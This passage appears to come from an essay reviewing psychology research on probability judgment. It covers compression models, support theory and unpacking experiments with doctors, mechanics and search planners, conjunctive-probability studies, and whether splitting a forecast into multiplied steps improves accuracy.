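The first chain fits Yudkowsky's complaint. Each step falls from 95% to 86%, which together cuts the stepwise estimate almost in half, while the direct estimate is only about 5 points too low. Dividing the same event into twelve equally likely steps would reduce the stepwise estimate to 21%. With a d of 0.25, as in the weather experiments, the six-step estimate would be 15%.

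In the second chain, compression leaves every step at 50%, so the stepwise estimate is correct. The direct estimate is about seven times too high, and its error accounts for the whole gap between the two estimates.

Both estimates are too high in the third chain, where each step has a 10% probability but is judged to have an 18% probability. The stepwise estimate is nearly six times the true probability, and the direct estimate is about 100 times.

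The stepwise estimate is never above the direct one in the table, and this is true of every chain of two or more steps if the same d applies throughout. For two steps with true probabilities a and b, subtracting the stepwise estimate from the direct one gives:

d(1 − 2d)(2ab − a − b) + d(1 − d)

This difference is never less than d², so it is positive whenever there is any compression. For a longer chain, we can treat the first two steps as a single step and repeat the argument. Zhu and colleagues give the two-step formula and report that earlier experiments found a reliable difference in the direction compression implies. Compression would therefore make a stepwise estimate lower than a direct one whether the true probability is high or low.

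The direct estimate may also be more compressed than the estimates of the individual steps. Both models allow for a larger d when people judge a combination of events, either because there is more to misread or because each case takes longer to check. If d were 0.15 for the whole event, the direct estimate for the second chain would be 16% instead of 11%.

### When compression lowers the product

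A chain can contain both likely and unlikely steps. To see which have more influence, note that compression changes a step from p to p + d(1 − 2p). In other words, it multiplies the step by 1 + d(1/p − 2). If d is small, the proportional changes roughly add up, so the product of n steps changes by a fraction of about:

d × (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ − 2n)

The product falls if the reciprocals of the probabilities add up to less than 2n, and rises if they add up to more. This can be restated using the harmonic mean, which is the number of steps divided by the sum of those reciprocals. **Compression lowers the product when the harmonic mean of the steps is above one half, and raises it when the harmonic mean is below one half.**

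The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the least likely steps. This makes sense here because a change of a few percentage points in a step's probability has a larger proportional effect on the product when that probability is small. Raising a step from 10% to 18% nearly doubles the product, while lowering one from 95% to 86% reduces it by less than a tenth.

Suppose a chain has five steps at 95% and one at 10%. With a d of 0.1, compression raises the estimate for the whole chain from 7.7% to 8.5%, because the proportional increase in the unlikely step outweighs the decreases in the other five. This rise is consistent with the steps' harmonic mean of 39%, whereas their ordinary average of 81% might suggest that compression would lower the product.

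The rule always holds when the harmonic mean is above one half, where compression lowers the product for any d. When the harmonic mean is only slightly below one half, compression can still lower the product unless d is very small. For example, changing the unlikely step in the last chain from 10% to 14% gives a harmonic mean of 48%, but a d of 0.1 still lowers the estimate from 10.8% to 10.0%.

### Other forms of compression

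The linear formula has a large effect on steps that are nearly certain. With a d of 0.1, it puts a ceiling of 90% on the average judgment of any step, even one that is bound to succeed. Another account avoids this by working with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 95% corresponds to odds of 19. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, report very similar distortions of probability in decision-making, perception and movement. Their formula, which *Probabilistic Inference* sets out, uses the logarithm of the odds:

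log-odds of the judgment = γ × log-odds of p + (1 − γ) × log-odds of p₀

Here p₀ is the probability at which people's judgments are accurate, and γ controls how strongly they pull other probabilities towards it. A γ of 1 means no distortion, and a γ below 1 means compression. If p₀ is 50% and γ is 0.6, a true 95% becomes 85%, almost the same as in the linear model with a d of 0.1. But 99% becomes 94%, compared with 89% in the linear model, and 99.9% becomes 98.4%, compared with 90%.

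These differences matter in a long chain. For ten steps that each have a 99% probability, the linear formula reduces the estimate from 90% to 32%, while the log-odds formula reduces it only to 54%. Under the log-odds formula, compressing steps above one half still lowers the product and compressing steps below one half still raises it, but the harmonic-mean rule no longer shows exactly where the two effects cancel.

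Researchers have not settled on an explanation for the log-odds pattern. *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019) attributes it to limits on the range of log-odds the mind can represent, and notes that experimenters can change the strength of the distortion and the point where it disappears. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) describes several rival explanations and says the process remains unclear. The pattern also varies between people. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, most of the 22 participants overestimated low relative frequencies and underestimated high ones, but a few did the opposite.

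Compression in a group's average can also come from a minority of its members. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that some people say "fifty-fifty" to mean they don't know. If a fifth of a group answers 50% to every question and everyone else answers accurately, the group's average follows the linear formula with a d of 0.1, even though four-fifths of its members show no compression.

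For such a group, the result depends on when the answers are averaged. With six steps at 95%, averaging the answers to each step and then multiplying the averages gives 40%, as in the first chain. If each person multiplies their answers first, four-fifths of the group get the correct 74% and the rest get 1.6%, for an average of 59%.

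## Experiments that split an event into alternative ways it could happen

Support theory and compression both imply that people give an event a higher total probability when asked about each of its alternatives separately. Psychologists have tested this with alternatives joined by "or", such as the possible diagnoses for one patient. In the usual design, one group judges a general category, such as "any other illness", and another group judges a list of the illnesses in that category. The category and the list cover the same possibilities, so the two groups should give the same total on average.

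### A car that will not start

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) reports an early experiment that removed items from a list instead of adding them. It used fault trees, which are diagrams that sort everything that could go wrong with a system into branches. The tree for a car that fails to start had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems".

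One group of experienced mechanics saw the whole tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and divided the cases among the branches. A second group saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. Cars still fail to start for the missing reasons, so the second group should have counted those cases under "all other problems". For example, if the first group put 40 cases under the three branches and 5 under "all other problems", the second group should put 45 under "all other problems". The mechanics actually raised that category by only about half as much as they should have. In the example, that would mean putting 25 cases there and spreading the other 20 over the remaining branches.

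College students were also insensitive to missing branches. In a related test, Fischhoff and colleagues presented one branch as two separate branches, and people then judged it more important.

Later researchers called the failure to adjust for missing branches the pruning bias. In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate, but even they moved too little into the "all other" category.

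Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons for the bias. The missing causes may not come to mind, which is support theory's explanation. The remaining labels may be ambiguous, so people assign missing causes to the branches still shown. Or people may find the tree credible and assume it includes every important cause.

### Whether the question gives a hint

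The last of these reasons would make the bias fairly sensible. The items on a knowledgeable person's list are evidence about what usually goes wrong. Similarly, if a researcher asks someone about a particular illness, that person may suppose the researcher has a reason for asking.

Tversky and Koehler tested this explanation in *Support Theory* by choosing each person's question at random. They told people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples who have exactly that many children. A person whose number ended in 2 estimated how many couples have two children, knowing that the 2 came from a telephone number. The average estimates for the ten digits added up to more than 100%, which the true percentages cannot do because a couple can have only one number of children.

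This is a demanding test, because Tversky and Koehler also found that subadditivity is weaker when people judge frequencies, such as a percentage of couples, than when they judge probabilities. The test shows that people overestimate a named possibility even when naming it gives them no information. It does not rule out that hints affect judgments when somebody has chosen the list, as with a fault tree or Kaufman's 24 causes of failure in cryonics, because readers can reasonably take the choice of items as information.

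### Doctors and lists of diagnoses

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half did the same for a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Redelmeier and colleagues told both groups that the woman had only one condition and that their answers should add up to 100%.

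The doctors with the short list assigned 50% to "none of the above". Those with the long list assigned a total of 69% to the illnesses that option covered. Since the answers had to add up to 100%, the extra probability came from the two diagnoses named on both lists. The average for gastroenteritis, one of the two, fell from 31% to 16%. Partition dependence could have contributed to the shift, because an even split over the listed options would give the other illnesses one third on the short list and two thirds on the long one.

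Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, mailed the same case and two others to 300 Dutch family doctors, of whom 86 replied. Again, some saw two diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw five and "other". They marked each answer on its own scale. The question stated that the patient had only one of the illnesses, but nothing made them check that their answers added up to 100%.

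| Case | "Other" on the short list | The same illnesses on the long list |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and colleagues, abdominal pain | 50% | 69% |
| Witteman and colleagues, abdominal pain | 66% | 123% |
| Witteman and colleagues, second case | 33% | 84% |
| Witteman and colleagues, third case | 37% | 112% |

The Dutch totals look much worse mostly because the instruction about 100% was missing. Dividing each Dutch answer to the abdominal case by the sum of all the answers gives "other" 54% on the short list and 68% on the long one, close to the Stanford figures.

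In the Stanford study, gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its probability fell by half when the list grew. In the Dutch survey, the two diagnoses on both lists changed little on average, from 25% to 30% and from 31% to 29% in the abdominal case. Support theory implies that diagnoses on both lists should lose probability, but in these studies that happened only when the doctors had to make their answers add up to 100%.

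### Outcomes of a heart attack

In a second experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility. The average estimates added up to 164%: 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that.

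The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they were less likely to take the question as a hint. Redelmeier and colleagues also checked whether people exaggerate the chance of any outcome they are asked to judge. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, totaling 99%. The physicians' excess over 100% therefore depended on leaving several alternatives unnamed, as support theory claims.

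Compression implies the same pattern, and the Dutch totals fit its formula well. With a d of 0.2, answers should add up to 120% on a three-option list and 180% on a six-option list. The Dutch doctors' answers added up to 121% or 122% on the short lists and between 168% and 198% on the long ones.

A constant linear pull cannot by itself account for these results, because some of the individual averages are too low. With a d of 0.2, no average judgment can fall below 20%, yet one diagnosis in the second Dutch case averaged 9% on the short list and 6% on the long one. The Tel Aviv total would need a d of 0.32, which implies a minimum of 32%, but the physicians' average for dying in hospital was 14%. A weaker pull could still have added to the effect of the unnamed alternatives.

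Listing alternatives can also change what people decide to do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with fever, headache and a long-standing immune disease to 148 medical students. One version said many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. The share of students who would order a brain scan was 20% with the short version and 32% with the long one. This effect may not be general. In the first study of *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), which was about travel, unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions but had no direct effect on whether they would switch from flying to the train.

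### Search planners and the rest of the world

In most of these experiments, the list described the possibility people were judging. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) also unpacked the alternative to it, in a setting where people assign probabilities as part of their work.

When someone goes missing in the wilderness, the planning team marks out a search area and divides it into segments. Each planner gives a probability to every segment and to "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the area. The team averages the answers and searches the most likely segments first. If the team searches a segment and finds nobody, the planners lower that segment's probability and raise all the others, including that of the rest of the world. Because nobody searches the rest of the world, its probability keeps rising until the team decides to extend the search.

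Hill suspected that dividing a search area into segments makes planners too confident that the missing person is inside it. He recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference. On average, they had taken part in 76 incidents, including 26 as planners. He interviewed them one at a time about an invented case in which a 27-year-old deer hunter had failed to meet his partner. A map showed the search area of 29 square kilometres and the place inside it where the partner had last seen him. Streams and lakes formed most of the boundary, so there were few ways out.

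Hill randomly divided the planners into two groups of 16. Every planner first judged the chance that the hunter was inside the area and the chance that he was outside it. One group then judged the probability that he was in each of five segments of the area. The other judged the probability of each of five ways he could have left, such as along a trail to the north or across a stretch of boundary that searchers had marked only with tape. Finally, everyone judged the two original possibilities again.

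| Group | Inside, before | Inside, after | Outside, before | Outside, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged five segments | 81% | 85% | 16% | 14% |
| Judged five ways out | 78% | 78% | 19% | 22% |

In his text, Hill reports that the chance of being outside rose by over 4 points among planners who had considered the ways out and fell by nearly 3 points among those who had considered the segments. The changes in his table are slightly smaller. The difference between the two groups' changes was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.038).

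A gap of this size could affect a real search. Suppose one planner starts with a 14% chance that the hunter is outside the search area and another starts with 22%, the two groups' final averages, and each sweep of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding him if he is inside it. After two failed sweeps, the first planner puts the chance that he is outside at 39% and the second puts it at 53%. The first planner needs a third failed sweep to conclude that he is more likely outside than inside. This example uses the whole gap between the groups, although they already differed by 3 points before they saw the lists.

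The result is weaker evidence about unpacking the alternative because only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had unpacked. The more experienced planners did so no less often than the others (8 of 16, compared with 3 of the 16 less experienced planners), though the difference could be due to chance.

Second, the average estimate that the hunter was inside the area stayed at 78% in the group that considered the ways out, while the average estimates for inside and outside together rose from 97% to 100%. Some of the gain may have come from planners making their two answers add up to 100%. As with the Dutch doctors, unpacking one alternative raised its estimated probability without visibly lowering the other's.

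Third, the planners judged the five parts separately before they judged the whole again, and many would have noticed that the parts came to more than their first answer. Among those who judged the ways out, the five probabilities added up to 72% on average, although these planners had first given "outside" only 19%. For the segments, the total was 107%, up from an initial 82%. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole. Their final answers moved only slightly towards these totals, so how the answers were combined mattered far more than reading the list. Adding up the five ways out would have led a planner to believe that the hunter had probably left the area, but a planner who considered them and then judged the whole would still have given that about one chance in five.

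Hill also cites a 2003 study that found a pattern close to the one in his planners. In that study, 65% of physicians were subadditive when they estimated the probabilities of possible causes of a patient's chest pain.

### Lists that make an event seem less likely

The lists so far contained plausible examples of the general category. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) varied how typical the examples were. They asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was caused by disease, and worded the cause in three ways. One version just said "disease". The second listed typical fatal diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, and the third listed less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis. Both lists ended with "or any other disease", so all three versions covered every death from disease.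 People gave a lower probability when the question listed the less typical diseases than when it just said "disease".

This contradicts support theory's first inequality, as did the similar drop Hadjichristidis and colleagues found in 2001. In both cases people gave one answer for the whole list, so the results do not show what happens when people judge each item separately and add up the answers.

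Compression cannot explain the lower answer, because all three wordings describe the same event. Partition dependence does not obviously explain it either, because the typical and untypical lists can have the same number of items.

Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz (1999), in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment*, reported a different kind of exception, in which nobody saw a list. They asked questions whose answers few people know. For example, they told people that gasoline and alcohol freeze at different temperatures, then asked some to judge the chance that gasoline has the higher freezing point and others to judge the chance that alcohol does. Exactly one of these must be true, but the two average answers added up to less than 100%.

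The revised equation that Idson and colleagues proposed in 2001 allows this if people focus too much on the answer they are not judging, but support theory's original equation and the linear compression formula do not.

The contrast with the medical students, whose probabilities for survival and death added up to 99%, may come from the amount of evidence. The students had a detailed case to think about. Someone who knows nothing about freezing points has little evidence for either answer, and may give a low probability to whichever one the question names. The excess over 100% in other experiments is therefore not universal, and it might shrink or reverse when people have almost no evidence.

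### One large risk or several small ones

In all the experiments above, people supplied the probabilities themselves. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor (2023) studied what happens when a researcher supplies them. In one of their 13 experiments, people read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new infection. One group read that a single kind of flea accounted for the whole 58%. The other group read a list of seven kinds with small percentages, such as 8% and 10%, that added up to 58%. Both groups then marked how likely the infection was on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely". Those who saw the seven small risks rated the infection as less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor called this the unlikelihood effect and suggested that seeing low percentages makes people think of the outcome as unlikely.

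Listing the causes made the outcome seem less likely, but the conflict with support theory may be only apparent. The text gave the percentage for every cause, so people did not need the list to remind them of a forgotten possibility. They had to notice the total or add up the parts.

In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) argued that a minority of people produce much of the effect. They reanalysed the original data and found that most people in the groups with several small risks answered near the correct total, while a few answered far below it. In most of the experiments, the difference between the groups was largest among the lowest 10% to 30% of answers and shrank or disappeared among higher ones.

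They then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the seven percentages, which gives about 8%, instead of adding them. Of the people who saw one risk, 84% mentioned the 58% figure in their explanations, compared with 61% of those who saw seven. The effect disappeared among people who mentioned this figure, but the two groups differed by 1.17 standard deviations among those who did not. People wrote these explanations after answering, so some may have been justifying a low answer they had reached in another way.

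Three further versions of the experiment, with about 400 people each, tested the explanation more directly. Without any help, the groups differed by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart of the risks reduced the difference to 0.23, and the remaining difference disappeared when Ingendahl and colleagues excluded people who could not recall the total. When people first solved a similar sum about car ownership, the difference was zero.

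Confusion about the total explains only part of the effect. In another experiment, one group read that a lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system in 96% of people by affecting one protein. The other group read about 21 proteins, with percentages from 2% to 8% and no stated total. The second group's answers were lower by 1.39 standard deviations, or by 0.87 with a pie chart. In a final experiment, everyone read that a pollen allergy affects 86% of people, and one group then learned that 46% get it from one pollen and 40% from another. That group still gave lower answers than the group that read about a single pollen. Excluding people who did not know the total reduced the effect in both experiments but did not remove it.

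The participants in these experiments were like someone reading another person's forecast. A forecaster who adds up the probabilities of seven routes to an outcome may get a total that is too high, while a reader who sees only the seven small numbers may underestimate the outcome's probability. The same list can lead to both errors, so an experiment on readers cannot show whether the forecaster's own estimate was too high or too low.

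### Finding out which answer is more accurate

Random assignment lets researchers attribute a difference between two groups to the wording, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Either of the Stanford doctors' answers, 50% or 69%, could be more accurate, depending on how many such patients have one of those illnesses.

When judgments that cover all the possibilities add up to more than 100%, some of them must be too high. The Tel Aviv physicians' averages totaled 164%, so they were too high by a combined 64 points or more. The total doesn't show which of the four outcomes the physicians overestimated, but Redelmeier and colleagues also compared the averages with published frequencies, and all four were above them.

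In the causes-of-death figures, by contrast, the list gave the more accurate answer, because the answer to the general question was far too low. For the heart attack patient, each separate judgment was already too high. Both results fit the idea that naming a possibility raises its judged probability. Whether this makes judgments more accurate depends on the size and direction of the error people would have made without the list.

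The unlikelihood experiments also have a correct answer, because the text gives participants the total probability. Anyone who put the infection risk near 8% was mistaken, whatever the reason. Such a mistake is easier to establish for an invented flea than for a forecast, where nobody has been given the total.

Hill could not check his planners' probabilities against a correct answer, because the hunter was fictional. He still suggested that planners consider how the person might have left the area before dividing it into segments, because searches most often drag on when the person has left and the planners extended the search too late. But this pattern in prolonged searches is little evidence of how often lost people leave the area overall. Hill also warned that the change could make planners abandon an area too soon. Searchers often walk past a lost person on the first or second attempt,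 and finding a small child or someone with dementia can require an almost exhaustive search close to where they disappeared. He called for studies that compare planners' probabilities with where missing people are found.

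## Experiments on events that need every step to happen

A conjunctive event happens only if every one of its steps does, unlike the lost hunter's exit from the search area in Hill's study, which could have happened in any one of five ways. Psychologists have studied conjunctive events since the 1960s, usually by telling or showing people the probability of each step and asking how likely it is that every step happens. The steps are mostly independent, like spins of separate wheels, so multiplying their probabilities gives the correct answer. When people judge the whole event without multiplying, their answers are usually much too high.

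### Direct estimates of a whole series

Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, considered cases where success depends on choosing correctly at each of several stages, such as a journey with several changes of transport. Participants thought that three events with a 50% chance each had a 30% chance of all happening, but the correct answer is 12.5%. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they overestimated the chance that a whole series would succeed and underestimated the chance of at least one success. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, ran a similar test with spinners and found errors of about the same size.

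| Chance of each of three events | Correct chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues | Bar-Hillel | Fischhoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 30% | – | 34% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | – | – | 8% |

The estimates are two to three times too high when each event has a 50% chance, and about forty times too high when each has a 12.5% chance.

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, explained the error by anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting it too little. They describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though the chance of winning was 48%, slightly lower than the 50% chance for the single draw. Tversky and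 Kahneman's explanation was that people started from 90% and didn't lower it enough to allow for the repeated draws.

The same account applies to disjunctive events. If only 10% of the marbles are red, the chance of at least one red in seven draws is 52%. Most people preferred the single draw with a 50% chance, presumably because they started from 10% and did not raise their estimate enough.

People also anchor on the partial results of calculations they haven't finished. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. The students' median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, so their first few multiplications gave smaller results, and their median answer was 512.

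Tversky and Kahneman thought that anchoring makes people too optimistic about plans. A product launch needs a series of things to go well, and it can easily fail even if each of them is likely. They expected the opposite error with a nuclear reactor, which malfunctions if any essential component fails. People who start from the small chance that a given component fails would underestimate the danger.

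Yudkowsky objects that multiplying makes likely events look improbable. With the marbles, the multiplied answer is correct and the direct judgment is too high. Both accounts predict that a stepwise estimate will be lower than a direct one, but they differ on which is more accurate. The marble experiment is an easy case for multiplying because the researcher supplies the probability of every step. A forecaster has to estimate those probabilities, and multiplying doesn't correct errors in the estimates.

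### Spinners, a leaking landfill and events people made up

Fischhoff tested whether people would do better with events that are easy to picture. He showed them sets of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. There were 12 sets, and the correct answer for each was 0.2%, 1.6% or 12.5%.

The chance that several events all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one. Fischhoff counted how often people broke this rule, ignoring violations of up to two percentage points with the spinners. Only 22% of people obeyed it for all 12 sets. About 45% broke it no more than twice, while 27% broke it at least ten times.

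He presented the task in several ways, but people's average estimates did not differ reliably between them. Some people imagined winning $100 if all three arrows stopped on black, some imagined the spinners turning one after another, and some saw percentages instead of spinners. People judged single spinners fairly accurately, so most of the error came from how they combined the three.

Difficulty writing small numbers can't explain the result either. Another group coloured in three blank spinners to design a lottery with a 25% chance of winning. They coloured about 40% of each spinner, which gives a chance of about 6%.

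In a version of the task that resembles a stepwise risk forecast, Fischhoff asked people to consider a landfill that would make someone ill only if chemicals leaked, the person came into contact with them, and the contact caused illness. Three spinners showed the risk at each stage. About half of the participants broke the rule no more than twice, and 23.5% broke it at least ten times. The results differed little between participants who imagined the risk to themselves and those who imagined it to somebody else.

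Later in the same session, 43 of these people made up their own events, such as an international event with a 75% chance of happening, and estimated the chance that three of them would all occur. In 42% of their answers, they rated the combination as more likely than its least likely part. Those who had made this error with the landfill tended to make it again, which suggests that it depends partly on the person.

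A mixture of two kinds of people would roughly reproduce the averages in the table. If half of a group multiplied correctly and the other half repeated the probability of a single event, the group's average estimates for the three rows would be 31%, 13% and 6%. A constant linear pull towards the middle fits less well, because it would need a d of about 0.29 to produce Fischhoff's 34% but only about 0.08 to produce his 8%.

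The mixture is still a simplification. For three spinners with a 12.5% chance each, people who mostly obeyed the rule gave an average answer of 2%, ten times the correct one, while those who mostly broke it gave 17%, more than the chance for any one spinner. Someone can obey the rule without multiplying, since any answer up to 12.5% satisfies it.

Fischhoff concluded that anyone who wants to communicate a small risk should state it directly instead of presenting it as a combination of more likely events. A reader who sees only the probabilities of the steps in a forecast will probably think the overall probability is well above their product.

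### When "A and B" seems more likely than A

In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and was concerned about social justice as a student. They rank "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Costello and Watts report in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2017) that the rate of this error varies widely from one event to another.

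Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, dispute that answers like these are mistakes. They argue that the rule applies when everyone has the same knowledge of how the outcomes arise, but that in everyday life people expect to learn from what they hear. For a fair coin, four heads in a row are more probable than four heads followed by two tails. But four heads on their own suggest that the coin is biased, so the longer sequence looks less surprising. In their experiments, the effect weakened when they reworded the problems to remove this uncertainty, and when people had time to learn how the outcomes arose.

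This may account for some of the answers about Linda. It is a less convincing explanation for spinners, where people can see the mechanism and still overestimate the combined probability. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with one-off events, and events with and without causal links. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, but that all of them produce estimates that are too high.

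### Averaging instead of multiplying

Averaging the steps' probabilities is one strategy that would have this effect. Suppose a plan needs two unrelated steps, with probabilities of 80% and 40%. The plan's probability is their product, 32%, but averaging gives 60%, which is impossible because the plan can't succeed more often than its less likely step. The gap widens with more steps. For ten unrelated steps at 90% each, the average is still 90%, but the product is about 35%.

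Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, looked for averaging in judgments about real possibilities. They gave 39 people 16 pairs of future events, such as the United States opening its borders to everyone and English becoming its official language. For each pair, people estimated the probability of each event and of both happening. The average estimates were 15% for open borders, 46% for official English, and 26% for both, which is close to halfway between the first two.

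People's answers broke the rules of probability on 56% of trials. Khemlani and colleagues counted a violation whenever the three answers implied a negative probability for some combination of events. For example, the average answers about open borders and official English imply a −11% chance of open borders without official English. An estimate for both events can also break the rules by being too low. Someone who gives two events 70% and 75%, and both together 40%, implies a −5% chance that neither happens. Because the 56% includes more than one kind of error, it does not measure how often people overestimated the combination.

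On 28% of trials, people gave an answer within five points of the product of their two probabilities. Violations were less common when people estimated the separate events first (51%) than when they started with the combination (62%). Khemlani and colleagues suggest that having the two numbers in mind makes it easier to multiply them.

Even the people who multiplied were not making proper stepwise estimates. Khemlani and colleagues had chosen pairs in which one event would make the other more or less likely, but they did not ask for conditional probabilities. For example, people put the chance of an upturn in the American economy at 36%, of Obama's re-election in 2012 at 55%, and of both together at 38%. Multiplying the first two figures gives 20%. If an upturn would have raised Obama's chance to 80%, the right calculation is 0.36 × 0.80, or 29%, which is lower than the direct estimate and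 higher than the simple product.

### What happens when people can see their own numbers

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version of averaging that gives more weight to the less likely event. If that event receives 80% of the weight, probabilities of 80% and 40% give an estimate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 80% = 48%. This is still impossible, since the chance of both events happening can't exceed 40%. But this method ranks combinations fairly well, because a combination that includes a very unlikely event gets a low estimate.

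In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel learned what was in five boxes of marbles by watching samples from each. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or a particular kind from each of two boxes. Their estimates for two boxes were 18 points too high on average. After watching a second round of samples, the students ranked the combinations better, and the correlation between their estimates and the correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.62, but the estimates were still 17 points too high.

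A second experiment, with 41 students, tested whether people had difficulty because they had to remember the parts while combining them. About half of the students could see their own estimates for each box while they judged the combinations. Their answers were 8 points too high on average, compared with 20 points for the students who had to rely on memory. Weighted averaging described the answers better than multiplying did for 18 of the 21 students in the memory group, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates.

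Nilsson and colleagues also found that the students who could see their numbers differed sharply. In the last round, eight of the 20 almost never gave a combination a higher probability than its less likely part, while six did so nearly every time. Writing down the steps evidently helps some people a great deal, while others keep averaging. An instruction to multiply would remove this difference, since everyone would combine the numbers in the same way.

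The remaining errors would then come from the students' estimates for the individual boxes. In the first experiment, two of the boxes contained 95% solid marbles and 5% striped ones. On average, the students put the chance of drawing a solid marble at 83% for one box and 82% for the other. Multiplying those averages gives a 68% chance of drawing two solid marbles, when the correct figure is 90%. For striped marbles, the averages were 24% and 27%, which give a 6% chance of drawing two, when the correct figure is 0.25%.

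These products come from group averages, so they don't show how any one student would have done. But the students made both of the errors that matter for a stepwise estimate. Their direct judgments of combinations were too high on average, which is a reason to multiply. Their estimates for the separate boxes were compressed, which made the first product too low and the second too high.

### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

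Research offers some support for decomposition, the practice of splitting a question into parts and combining the answers. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, worked out mathematically how random errors in the parts affect the combined estimate, and compared the resulting error with the error in a direct judgment. Their analysis concerns consistency, and a consistent method can still give answers that are always too low.

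Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, also measured accuracy. In two experiments, they compared direct judgments with estimates that people built from conditional probabilities, and found that the built-up estimates were more reliable and more accurate. They thought that combining the numbers mathematically reduced random error and made the judgments less extreme.

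Their method uses a related event that may or may not happen and combines the estimates for both cases, so this is not direct evidence for multiplying a chain of steps. Suppose the family hoping to move by September think that interest rates have a 60% chance of falling. They give themselves a 70% chance of moving if rates fall and a 40% chance if they don't. Their estimate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40%, or 58%.

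The result is a weighted average of 70% and 40%, so it always lies between them. The method therefore tends to avoid extreme answers, whereas a chain's estimate moves closer to zero with every step below 100%. The method also covers every route to the outcome, because rates must either fall or not fall, while a chain that lists only one route leaves out any others.

Random errors also behave differently. Suppose each number the family writes down is typically off by 10 points, and the errors are unrelated. Their 58% estimate will typically be off by about 8 points, because the errors partly cancel. If they instead multiply three steps that each have an 80% chance, the product of 51% will typically be off by about 11 points. Judging the whole event directly, with the same noise, would typically put them off by 10 points, so multiplying the steps doesn't make their estimate more consistent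 in this example.

The benefits that Kleinmuntz and colleagues found may not extend to events that need every step to happen. According to a summary posted with the Effective Altruism Forum article *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, there is likewise only weak evidence that multiplying the probabilities of the parts improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. One commenter replied that the answer must depend on the question, since splitting it up clearly helps with some estimates, such as the mass of the Earth. The commenter thought research would be more useful if it identified which kinds of splitting help.

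### Listing the steps without multiplying

Listing steps can also change people's judgments when they don't multiply probabilities. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people who listed the steps of a task estimated that it would take longer, and were less likely to underestimate the time. This supports Kaufman's argument that writing out the steps protects against the planning fallacy.

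The result does not apply directly to probabilities. Times add up, so remembering a forgotten step, such as booking a removal van, can lengthen the family's estimate of how long the move will take but not shorten it. A list of steps could raise or lower a probability, because it can remind a forecaster of reasons for success as well as ways to fail.

A LessWrong user spent a few hours searching the psychological literature for experiments that would support Yudkowsky's charge, and posted an informal review. Most of the experiments it covered involved alternatives joined by "or". In the nearest match, people judged how severely to punish an oil refinery for pollution that had increased respiratory disease. They wanted a harsher punishment when the question named particular diseases, such as asthma and lung cancer.

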